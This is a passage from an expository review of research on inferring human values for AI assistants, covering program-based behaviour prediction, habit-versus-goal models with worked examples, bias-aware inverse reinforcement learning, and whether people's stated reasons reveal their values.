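The first factor on the right is the probability the language model assigned to the program's text. To calculate the second, ROTE assumes that the person does what the program predicts with probability 1 − ε at each step, and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. If two programs start with equal weight, one that matches 18 of 20 actions ends up with about 91,000 times the weight of one that matches 15. ROTE predicts the next action by running the programs and taking a weighted vote.

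In one illustration, a household robot picks up a toy. This action fits both programs that tidy the toys into the bedroom and programs that put them on chairs in the living room, so ROTE gives some weight to each kind. Once the robot has put the toy on a chair, the second kind gets most of the weight, and ROTE can use it to predict many further steps with little computation.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with behaviour cloning, with asking a language model directly for the next action, and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals and then calculates which of them best explain the behaviour. The table gives each method's best accuracy across the language models and settings tried. The published tables do not include behaviour cloning, but ROTE was significantly more accurate than it in all three settings.

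| Whose actions | Prediction | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in a grid world | Several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in the same grid world | Several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Language-model agents in a simulated home | Next step | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Only the middle row concerns people. Random guessing among the grid world's six actions would be right about 17 percent of the time, so the two rivals in that row did no better than chance, and ROTE did about twice as well. For this test, the researchers asked ten participants to act out ten scripts, such as patrolling the grid clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. This favours ROTE, because it looks for scripts and the participants had been told to follow them.

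Another 25 people watched 20 steps of this human play and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these people, even though they had first seen three extra examples of each player's behaviour. ROTE was better at predicting some repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, but people were much better at predicting goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues found that forcing the programs into a rigid set of states and transitions made predictions worse in the simulated home, and they suggest that methods that infer goals may work better in such settings.

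None of the alternatives was an IRL algorithm. AutoToM came closest, but it scored zero in every setting with two of the three language models, which suggests that these small models could not run it properly. The study is therefore good evidence that scripts can predict better than copied actions, but weak evidence that they predict better than inferred values.

Writing policies as programs weakens one argument for inferring rewards. Ng and Russell favoured rewards partly because they are succinct, but a policy written as a program can also be very short. "Follow the wall clockwise" covers every position in every grid. Given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in one layout, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in a new layout better than any of the alternatives, with no new evidence about the agent. Its predictions were less accurate than in the original layout. Some of the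 scripts also contained a goal, such as reaching a green block by the shortest path. A program can include such a goal without any measure of how much the person wants it.

### Value as a teacher

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, think that replacing value learning with policy learning does not get rid of value. Their argument starts from the policy-gradient theorem, on which most direct policy learning rests:

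∇J(π) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and J(π) is the policy's expected total discounted reward. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in the policy's settings that increases the quantity after it fastest, and E is an average over the states and actions the learner encounters. In words, the best way to improve the policy is to raise the probability of each action in proportion to its action value, Q(s, a).

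A policy learner doesn't need to store Q. The simplest algorithm of this type, REINFORCE, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each action and uses the total as an estimate of Q. It then uses the estimate to adjust the policy and discards it. Fox and Loewenstein describe such values as "volatile". The learner has to compute them to update its policy, but it doesn't use them when choosing actions.

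If each evening's immediate reward were the only thing that adjusted Nora's policy, she would come to make toast instead of cooking. To learn to cook, she has to credit tonight's work with tomorrow's leftovers. The juice example doesn't show this requirement, because each press is over as soon as the juice arrives, so reward and value are the same. Fox and Loewenstein point out that such one-step problems are extremely common in behavioural experiments, and they suspect that this has encouraged the mistaken belief that policies are learned from reward alone.

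They also question the claim that policy models are simpler. A policy model may have fewer parameters for a researcher to estimate, but a learner that uses REINFORCE has to remember a whole episode before learning from it, whereas a value learner can update after every step. The same question applies to the theory of appropriateness, which does without a reward function but needs a very large network.

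This reply is a stronger objection to the phrase "value-free reinforcement learning" than to the case against economic value. Hayden and Niv's own example includes a critic, and they argue against economic value, not expected reward. Learning a policy could require expected reward even if acting on it uses no values. Fox and Loewenstein themselves take many of the criticisms of value seriously. They would rather debate the objective that both kinds of algorithm share, and ask whether people maximise a discounted sum of rewards at all.

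### The reward behind the policy

Their reply might give IRL a new target, the reward that trained Nora's policy. An algorithm could try to recover that reward even if she no longer consults it, but it belongs to her past. Suppose she learned to cook while sharing a flat with friends who praised her stews. She now lives alone and nobody praises her, but she still cooks on 69 evenings in 100. An algorithm that assumes she is pursuing reward in her present circumstances will attribute her cooking to the taste or the leftovers, though neither had much to do with it.

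An algorithm that somehow traced Nora's cooking back to the praise would be right about the history but could still be wrong about what she wants. She might be glad to have learned to cook and embarrassed to have done it for approval. The signal that trains a policy only has to change behaviour, and it can do that whether or not the person would endorse the signal. Likewise, someone who recovered the exact rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops would know what the levers gave during training, but not whether the animal is thirsty today.

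The theory of appropriateness widens the gap between what trained a person's behaviour and what the person values. Leibo and colleagues leave open exactly how the network in a person's head learns, but the natural method they describe is to predict what comes next and learn from the errors. The signal that trained the person's behaviour would then be the accuracy of their predictions. It would be absurd to conclude that accurate prediction is what the person values, or that an assistant should serve them by making their life as predictable as possible.

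Someone who favours inferring values can fairly answer that the gap is often small. Food, warmth and affection train much of people's behaviour, and most people want them. A training reward is therefore decent evidence of what someone values, but behaviour alone doesn't show when that evidence is misleading. A system that learns only the policy avoids mistaking a training reward for a value, because it makes no judgement about what is good for the person. Jha and colleagues suggest that caregiving robots could use programs like ROTE's to anticipate daily routines. Such a robot could have the saucepan ready when Nora comes home, but it couldn't use the program to judge whether she would be better off with toast.

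## The case for modelling habits and goals together

A robot that has learned only Nora's routine can't judge what is good for her, and one that treats the whole routine as evidence of what she wants may judge wrongly. The middle position treats her behaviour as a mixture of habit and goal-directed choice. The observer fits both parts to her behaviour but infers reward only from the goal-directed part. This doesn't require habits to be common, because the fitted habit part can be small.

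The method needs a planner with two components. Psychologists and neuroscientists had already built several, mostly to explain how animals behave in the laboratory.

### A habit that grows by repetition alone

For a long time the standard model of a habit was a stored action value. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, a program keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to and chooses by that estimate, without predicting what will happen next. Such a program is fast and inflexible, as habits are, but it still learns from reward. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) returned to an older idea, that people and animals come to repeat whatever they have often done in a situation, whether or not it was rewarded.

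Their model has a habit controller, a goal-directed controller and an arbiter. The habit controller keeps a habit strength H(a), between 0 and 1, for each action a in a given situation, and updates all of them after every choice:

H(a) ← H(a) + α_H × [c(a) − H(a)]

Here c(a) is 1 if the person took action a and 0 if they did not, and α_H is a learning rate. The equation does not include reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, taking an action for the first time raises its habit strength from 0 to 0.1, and taking it again raises it to 0.19. Twenty repetitions in a row bring it to 0.88, and one lapse then lowers it to 0.79.

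The goal-directed controller does use reward. After each choice it moves its estimate for the chosen action towards the reward R that followed:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α_Q × [R − Q(a)]

*A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* (Collingwood, 2025) gives this simplified form, with a single type of reward. The original controller keeps a separate estimate for each type of reward, such as food and water, so its action values can change as soon as the animal's needs do.

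The arbiter combines the two into a "drive" towards each action:

D(a) = w × β_H × H(a) + (1 − w) × β_Q × Q(a)

The constants β_H and β_Q put habit strength and reward on a common scale. The drives then take the place of action values in the Boltzmann rule. The weight w comes from a further equation:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(k₁g − k₂h − k₃))

The quantity g measures how much the expected reward depends on the action taken, h measures how unequal the habit strengths are, and the three k's are constants. As one habit comes to dominate, w moves towards 1 and habit increasingly controls behaviour, but w moves towards 0 when the choice of action makes a big difference to the reward.

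The habit controller learns from every action, including those the goal-directed controller chose. Behaviour can therefore pass from goal-directed control to habit, as Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. Nora may start cooking because she wants leftovers and, after enough evenings, cook out of habit when the fridge is empty.

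### Devaluation in the model

Miller and colleagues tested the model by simulating classic animal experiments, including outcome devaluation. The simulated animal reproduced the known result that long training makes an action insensitive to devaluation.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a rat can press a lever for food or rest, food is worth 1 to it and rest 0.5, and it presses on every training trial. Let α_H be 0.01 and both β's be 10, with w fixed at one half, so that each drive is 5H + 5Q. The habit strength of pressing is 0.39 after 50 trials and 0.99 after 500. While the rat is hungry, it presses at least 98 percent of the time after either amount of training. If the food becomes worthless, the log-odds of pressing fall by 5 in both cases, but they start higher after the longer training. The briefly trained rat now presses 37 percent of the time and the long-trained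 rat 92 percent. In the full model the gap would be wider, because the arbiter would also give the stronger habit more weight.

Someone who watched only hungry rats would see hardly any difference between the two groups. IRL with an ordinary Boltzmann planner would infer a strong desire for food in both, and would predict the long-trained rats' behavior badly once they had eaten.

Another experiment helps to separate this model from the older one. The experimenters change the rules so that pressing delays the food and doing nothing brings it sooner. Animals with a strong habit keep pressing. A model-free learner should stop, because each disappointing press should lower the stored value of pressing until resting has the higher value. Disappointing presses wouldn't weaken a habit that is strengthened by repetition, and Miller and colleagues count the continued pressing as evidence that habits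 don't store values.

The chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues also describes a simulated reversal. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, and after 1,000 trials the two swap. The goal-directed controller soon learns that B is better. The habit controller keeps favouring A long after the swap, until the animal has been choosing B consistently for some time. An observer who began recording just after the reversal would see an animal working hard for no reward.

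Reproducing the broad pattern of known experiments doesn't establish that the model is right, and part of that pattern is uncertain in people. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) notes failed attempts to replicate the devaluation result in humans. It also notes that the brain circuits for habits and goals are well established, but the evidence for a separate arbiter between them is much weaker. The paper's own model has no arbiter. Support for each option builds until one reaches a threshold. Habit gives the usual option a head start, and goals determine how fast support for each option grows. This model also reproduces the devaluation and reversal results. It implies that habit influences quick choices more than slow ones, so decision times would give an observer extra evidence about habit's influence.

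Some more direct evidence suggests that habits form through repetition. Collingwood compared several models on data from people responding under tight time limits, and the model that best fit most participants included a habit learned from their own past actions. In mice, dopamine signals in one part of the striatum, a region involved in learning actions, matched errors in predicting the animal's action better than errors in predicting reward.

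### Coffee and tea

Suppose that for years the café at Nora's office sold only coffee, and she bought one every morning. It has now started selling tea, which she would slightly rather have. Let the log-odds of her choice be the difference in value plus twice the difference in habit strength:

log [P(coffee) / P(tea)] = [V(coffee) − V(tea)] + 2 × [H(coffee) − H(tea)]

Suppose the value difference is −0.5, in favour of tea, and the habit difference is +1, the largest the model allows. The log-odds are then −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and she buys coffee on about 82 percent of mornings. An ordinary IRL algorithm with β = 1 would infer that coffee is worth 1.5 more to her than tea. This inferred difference has the wrong sign, so an assistant that used it to order for her would choose the wrong drink every time. Another month of observations would mostly reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

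Now she visits a café across town, where nothing reminds her of the office counter. *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes habits as responses that a familiar context triggers without involving a goal. If without that cue the habit has no effect, her log-odds of ordering coffee are −0.5, and coffee falls to about 38 percent of her orders. The −0.5 is then the value difference, and the observer can subtract it from the log-odds of 1.5 at the office counter to get 2 for the habit term. Since he has assumed that habit counts double, the habit difference is +1.

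The subtraction works only if the cue is gone. A change of context should help, since *Balancing control* (Schwöbel, Markovic and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that habits form more readily in a specific context and are easier to break after it changes. But the smell of coffee and the morning queue may be much the same across town. If half the habit remains, she will order coffee 62 percent of the time, and the observer will conclude that she prefers it.

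The arbiter adds a difficulty, because the equation for coffee and tea holds its weights fixed, whereas in the full model losing the cue also shifts weight to the goal-directed controller. If the weight on goals rose from 0.5 at the office to 0.9 across town, the value term would change from −0.5 to −0.9, and the observer would estimate the habit term as 2.4 instead of 2. He would correctly infer which drink she prefers but not how strongly she prefers it.

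He also has limited time. If Nora chooses coffee 38 percent of the time, he would need about 65 visits to be fairly sure that she isn't tossing a coin. But her orders in the new café would also build a habit of buying tea there. With a habit learning rate of 0.01, she would be choosing coffee only about 31 percent of the time by the last visit. The new habit agrees with her preference, so an observer who ignored it would overestimate how much she likes tea.

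An observer who never sees her leave the office can use her past choices instead. Habit strength depends only on those choices, so with a complete record he can calculate it for every morning and check whether her choices follow it. Each tea she buys weakens the coffee habit a little. At the same learning rate, she would reach an even split after roughly 270 mornings and then drift towards tea, though her preference had never changed. Using a model with both terms, the observer can attribute the drift to a fading habit, while if he fitted ordinary IRL month by month, he would infer a change of taste.

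Experimenters can create such conflicts. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants practised a sequence of actions that earned high rewards, then faced similar-looking trials that called for a deliberate response. The practised action was right in some of these trials and wrong in others. Habit and goal conflict only when it is wrong, much as they do with Nora's tea. The researchers fitted the choices with a model that combines a controller that learns from reward with a value-free tendency to repeat actions.

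### Planners written by hand

Habit is only one reason why behaviour departs from what a person wants, and the same approach can handle others if a modeller can specify them. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for weak self-control and mistaken beliefs in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In one of their examples, a man walking to a vegetarian café for lunch passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If he had simply wanted doughnuts, he could have gone to a branch nearer his starting point. Modelling him as a planner who gives extra weight to immediate pleasure explains both his route and his lapse, and lets an observer infer that he preferred the café when he set out.

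The program uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations of preferences, beliefs and degree of bias that best explain a walker's choices. In a test, people saw the same choices and judged what the walkers preferred. They also used systematic errors to explain the choices, and seemed to allow for those errors when judging preferences. The experiment shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble those of human observers, who can also be wrong about each other.

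*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a different limitation, that nobody can plan everything in advance. Its simulated person searches a limited number of possibilities, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. In one puzzle, a player seeking a blue gem uses her only key on the first door, which brings her closer to the gem but leaves her unable to reach it. An observer who assumes that she plans well would doubt that she wanted that gem. The program infers both the goal and the short-sighted plan, so it correctly identifies the blue gem as her goal. Across a range of such puzzles, it inferred goals more accurately than a Bayesian IRL method, often with a small fraction of the computation.

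These planners don't include habits, but they separate what a person wants from what they do in the same way. They also require someone to identify the right limitation in advance, so some researchers try to learn the planner from data instead.

### When a bias makes a person easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's goals are often easier to infer than a rational person's if the observer knows exactly how the irrational person errs. They modelled each type of bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the immediate reward and the value of the states that may follow. For example, lowering the discount factor models a short-sighted person, and inflating the chances of good outcomes models an optimist.

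They then simulated biased people in 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. A program that knew the person's bias was given up to 30 steps of behaviour and had to infer which of 64 possible reward functions was the true one. Every bias except a form of loss aversion had at least one setting at which the program did better than it did with a perfectly rational person.

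Their driving example shows how this can happen. A rational driver behind slower traffic merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, because that is best in the long run either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if she likes speed and stays put if she doesn't. So only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals whether she likes speed.

A habit can be informative in the same way. Suppose Nora strongly prefers tea and the observer wants to know whether the value difference is −3 or −4. Without a habit, she would order coffee 5 percent of the time in the first case and 2 percent in the second, and those rates are hard to tell apart. A known coffee habit that adds 2 to the log-odds of ordering coffee raises them to 27 and 12 percent. Because the habit opposes her preference, it makes the strength of that preference easier to measure.

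This has a limit, because all the biases Chan and colleagues studied distort a valuation without replacing it. If the arbiter gives habit all the weight, Nora makes the same choices whatever she thinks of tea, so even an observer with the correct model learns nothing from her choices about what she wants now.

The study also found that a program that treated a biased person as merely noisy, as Boltzmann rationality does, could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guesses. Modelling the right type of bias, even without the exact parameters, was enough to beat the noisy model. Chan and colleagues tested all of this on simulated people whose reward functions they knew, because nobody has independent access to a real person's.

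### People who err the same way every day

The Boltzmann rule also treats each suboptimal choice as an independent error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although B is shorter. If the observer already knows that the commuter only wants to arrive quickly, those four days don't change the standard model's prediction for the fifth, which is still B, whereas most people would predict A.

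Their alternative applies the exponential to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is again the expected total discounted reward of policy π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but once a person has a policy, they stick to it. Suppose, to simplify, that the commuter either takes A nine days in ten or takes B nine days in ten, and that the second policy starts out four times as likely because B is shorter. On the first day, the model gives A a probability of 26 percent. After four days of A, the commuter almost certainly has the first policy, and the probability of A rises to 90 percent.

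Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their model predicted real players' actions far more accurately than Boltzmann rationality. It was about as accurate as behaviour cloning, which needed much more data from the same kitchen. It adapted to each player within a game of under three minutes. An artificial partner worked better with a simulated human when it used their model than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality.

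The model doesn't specify why people are consistent. The cause could be muscle memory, a fixed bias or limited thinking time, so the model covers habits without a separate habit term. In these tests it infers the policy, because the researchers supplied the reward, which in *Overcooked* is clear from the rules. They suggest that one could also run the model in reverse to infer rewards. An observer who did so would have to determine, without a fixed reward, whether the commuter takes route A because he is used to it or because it passes the park.

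### Rewards that depend on history

IRL methods for animal behaviour have mostly explained such cases in terms of reward. They account for the influence of the past by letting the animal's goal change. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, assume that at each step an animal is pursuing one of a few reward functions, and they train a small neural network to infer which one from everything the animal has done so far. In their model, the animal chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, given its current reward function.

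The first test of the method, PRISM, used a simulated agent that heads for a goal but may give up. Each time the agent hits a barrier, a hidden frustration counter goes up by one, which makes the agent more likely to turn back. PRISM tracked the rising frustration and recovered both the goal the agent started with and the one it switched to.

The main test used data from ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth of 127 locations. One location offered water, at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that has just drunk has no reason to wait at the spout, so a single fixed reward for water would describe its behaviour badly. PRISM found three reward functions, which the researchers named water, home and exploration. It also predicted held-out behaviour better than SWIRL, an earlier method that includes a fixed number of past states in its description of the current one. SWIRL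 quickly becomes unwieldy because tracking two locations at a time increases the number of states from 127 to 16,129.

Better prediction supports the claim that the mice switch between modes of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that each mode is a goal, because the model represents every mode as a goal. If a mouse runs back to the entrance along the same corridor because it has done so a hundred times, PRISM will still describe the run with a reward for being home. The researchers chose three modes partly because adding more did little to improve prediction and partly to match earlier work.

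*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a habit controller from the start into agents designed to behave like people. Its system, GEMS, simulates characters going about their day in three-dimensional homes. For the habit controller, a language model picks habits that suit the character from a collection of 571 everyday habits, each tied to a cue. The goal-directed controller uses a language model to propose actions, predict their results and score how well those results serve the current goal. An arbiter modelled on that of Miller and colleagues adds the two controllers' outputs together, giving habit more weight when the character is stressed, depleted or mentally overloaded. Habits made up 53 percent of the characters' actions under these conditions, compared with 41 percent normally.

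The researchers asked 94 people which of two behaviours looked more human. The participants preferred GEMS to a version with only the goal-directed controller. Against records of real human behaviour, they still picked GEMS 43 percent of the time for written sequences and 46 percent for videos. A language model also scored naturalness out of 100. The mixture seems to matter as well as the habits, because giving a rival system the same habits but no arbiter raised its score only from 48 to 53, while GEMS scored 90.

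GEMS uses the mixture to generate behaviour and doesn't infer rewards from anyone's behaviour. Its characters receive their goals as instructions, so it can't show whether an observer could infer a real person's goals from a similar mixture of behaviour.

### Which part counts as value

Critics can object that the modeller has decided in advance what the person wants. In Nora's case, the observer called one term "value" and the other "habit", but he could have called both value. Perhaps she finds it comforting to order her usual drink at the usual counter, and the comfort is worth 2 to her. Coffee is then worth 1.5 more than tea at the office, the same result as ordinary IRL. The comfort and habit accounts differ only in whether an assistant should bring her coffee. They make the same predictions everywhere, including the drop to 38 percent across town and the slow drift towards tea as the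 old routine weakens.

Researchers disagree about where the line between habits and goals lies. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines habitual behaviour as behaviour that maximises reward, and goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that aims at a particular state, such as being in a certain place. An observer using these definitions would have to infer the reward from habits. Because model-free learning uses values, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues instead classify it as goal-directed, though many others identify it with habit.

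No record of a person's true reward exists to settle such disputes. Chan and colleagues point out that in experiments on real people, if researchers are wrong about which biases affect a person's behaviour or reports of what they want, the same mistake will affect the preferences used to check the result.

Defenders can reply that every method draws this line somewhere. Ordinary IRL counts all consistent behaviour as value, a strong assumption that its users rarely state. A model with a separate habit term makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. The assumption can also be tested to some extent, because a habit in the psychological sense must persist when its outcome is no longer wanted. If coffee starts to upset Nora's stomach and she keeps buying it and pouring it away, a liking for coffee can't explain her behaviour. The test depends on the outcome really being unwanted,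 as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues showed.

This reply is a convincing answer to the claim that the division is arbitrary, and simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that even a rough division can be better than none. But devaluation only tests whether someone wants the outcome of an action, not whether they value the routine itself. Nora might enjoy queuing at the counter and greeting the barista even on days when she throws the coffee away. Her choices would look the same if she were acting from habit, though she could probably say whether she would mind if someone brought her tea.

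## The case for looking for values in reflection and speech

An assistant could ask Nora whether she would mind being brought tea. Some researchers think her answer would tell us more about her values than watching her buy coffee. They accept that people have values, and they look for them in the reasons people give for their choices and in what people still endorse after thinking it over. They think the process that selects each action, which may be a habit or a rule of thumb, is the wrong place to look.

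Most alignment research doesn't work this way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79 percent neither define nor describe values and 82 percent use preferences as a stand-in. The sample probably exaggerates the pattern, because it comes from papers citing four influential works, most of which are about training AI on human feedback.

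### What a reward function leaves out

People care about far more than their behaviour reveals. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx has never had to run from one, so no record of his behaviour would show this preference. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one there either, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

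De Font-Reaulx argues that a reward function can't support this kind of prediction because it records how much a person values each thing but not why. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination, which she values only because she expects it to protect her from flu. An IRL algorithm might mistakenly infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It also has no way to infer the more useful fact that she doesn't want flu.

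He traces the mistake to a conflation of reward with value in the sense of expected future reward. Miriam's choice reveals the value of vaccination to her, and an algorithm that labels this number "reward" treats a means as an end. He proposes instead to calculate the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic worth, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

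Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | ¬o)]

The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are Miriam's own. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her, staying well is worth 0, and she thinks vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 30 percent to 10 percent. The impact of vaccination is then −1 − (−3) = 2. If a sore arm from the vaccine is worth −0.5 to her, vaccination is worth 1.5 overall. If she then learns that she is already immune, the impact falls to zero and vaccination is worth −0.5. An assistant that had stored 1.5 as the reward for being vaccinated would still book the appointment.

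The same structure lets an observer infer one value from another. An observer who sees Miriam get the injection infers that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. The observer can then predict her attitude to things she has never encountered. If a new nasal spray would cut her risk to 5 percent without a sore arm, and she believes this, it would be worth 2.5 to her.

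The complaint about IRL is partly unfair. An algorithm whose states include having flu can assign the reward to that state, just as Nora's observer could assign it to tomorrow's leftovers. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the basic tools to represent such links. The harder problem is that several chains of reasons can explain the same choice. Miriam might have gone for her vaccination to protect her grandmother or because her employer required it. Asking her why she went would usually settle this more easily than waiting for her circumstances to change.

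De Font-Reaulx supports his argument with neuroscience suggesting that the brain computes expected values in a common currency, a claim Hayden and Niv dispute. The inference may not need that premise, since people can want one thing for the sake of another without computing a number for either. But it does depend on people's beliefs, which can be false. Someone might value smoking only because they think it is harmless, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an assistant should serve the value they have or the one they would have if they knew the facts.

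### Values as concepts learned through language

A more speculative hypothesis is that values such as honesty or loyalty are mainly linguistic concepts, which would explain why speech is a good place to look for them. On this view, a child learns them much as a language model learns words, by predicting what people will say, and so takes most of them from the surrounding culture. A system that learns from reward then attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts, helped by praise and blame.

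Reward also trains habits of action, which can fail to match the concepts. When people are hungry or in danger, reward governs what they do fairly directly. When they are comfortable, strong rewards are rare, and they rely more on their idea of what someone in their position ought to do.

The hypothesis fits the familiar facts that people often don't know what they want, act against the values they profess, and change those values after a conversation. It holds that the concept of a value such as freedom comes from language and the feeling becomes attached to it later, whereas the proposal that preferences sit in the brain's critic holds that such a value grows out of innate rewards. But it goes well beyond the evidence, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

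If the hypothesis is right, an AI trained on human writing should acquire much the same concepts, though engineers would still have to make it act on them. The hypothesis also implies that speech is flawed evidence of values, because hearing two ideas repeatedly mentioned together can transfer a good feeling from one to the other. Propaganda would work this way on this account. What someone says they value may therefore partly reflect what they have heard most often.

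### Preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to align an AI with, even if an algorithm could infer them perfectly. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct it from their values and reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide this process into three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. When Nora thinks about dinner, she might evaluate stew and toast separately for health, cost and effort. She then commensurates these judgements, or weighs them against each other, and decides.

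After a long day Nora may give effort more weight and choose toast. An observer who records only that she now prefers toast can't tell whether she has stopped caring about her health or is just tired. Sometimes weighing values produces no answer. A person may face a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better and yet not consider them equal. A single reward function can't represent this, because it has to rank one above the other or rate them equal.

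Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They object to using them for an assistant that helps someone across many situations and over many years, because the person's preferences will change. Some changes come from learning new facts, and an assistant could allow for these by asking what the person would prefer if better informed. But a person may also take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or come to want little because little is available. In these cases, better information doesn't show whether the earlier or the later preferences should count.

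Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standard of a good assistant as an alternative target. This assistant would still learn what its user prefers, but would treat those preferences as evidence instead of something to maximise. It would admit when it was unsure, leave hard choices to the user, and sometimes put the user's values ahead of an immediate request. They think current training is already closer to this standard than its usual description suggests, because raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

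This is a reasonable account of what an assistant should do with uncertain preferences, but the assistant still needs to find out what a person values. It can't give Nora's values priority over her requests without knowing what those values are.

### Recording what people say

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing down what people say they value is not enough. It shares the objection to preferences, because someone who puts work before relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. But it argues that plain text can be similarly ambiguous. When asked for their values, people often offer slogans such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a political side or stand for a more complex view about children's welfare. In a long conversation with an AI, a user may also accept the model's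 suggestions, which the system then records as the user's own values.

Edelman and colleagues want a format that restricts what counts as a value without dictating which values people should hold. One example is moral graph elicitation, from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If a participant answers "pro-life", the interview moves on to what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. The model records these criteria on a "values card", leaving out any that are only a means to something else. The graph links pairs of cards for the same situation and shows which one participants consider wiser.

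The cards contain reasons that a ranking of replies would leave out. But the method assumes people can identify what they attend to when they choose, and psychologists have long doubted this.

### Whether people know their own reasons

*Stranger than Fiction* recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means answering a question without having access to the true answer and without intending to deceive.

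People can also confabulate about moral questions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings. When the participants read out their answers and explained them, 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had first given. Nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed even for statements originally rated at an extreme of the scale.

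Defenders can point out that participants corrected almost half the reversals, and more often when their original rating was stronger. Ticking a box in a park also involves little reflection. But the participants' fluent arguments are a problem for interviews too, because they suggest that giving a good reason for a view is weak evidence that the person already held it.

The best evidence for the defenders' side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size and traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a similar study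 of films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

Morris and colleagues also paid other people to infer the weights after seeing all of a participant's choices. For homes, the participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films, five times as much. So the participants were not just inferring their reasons from their choices, as the observers had to.

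The results are limited evidence about values. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, though the correlations remained high without those participants. More importantly, the researchers estimated the "true" weights from the choices themselves, so any value that people reported but that didn't show in their choices would have counted as an error. The study therefore shows that people can describe how they chose, which could save an assistant many observations, but it can't show that speech reveals values missing from behaviour.

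Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply differently to the charge of rationalisation. They argue that even if reasons don't usually cause actions, they can still justify them, and an assistant that tries to act in ways its user could justify needs to know those reasons. This answers the stockings experiment well, since nobody would want an assistant to learn a preference for things on the right. It works less well against the reversed survey, where people could justify either side. An assistant would need a further check, such as asking again on another day to see whether the reasons stay the same.

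### Whether stated values guide action

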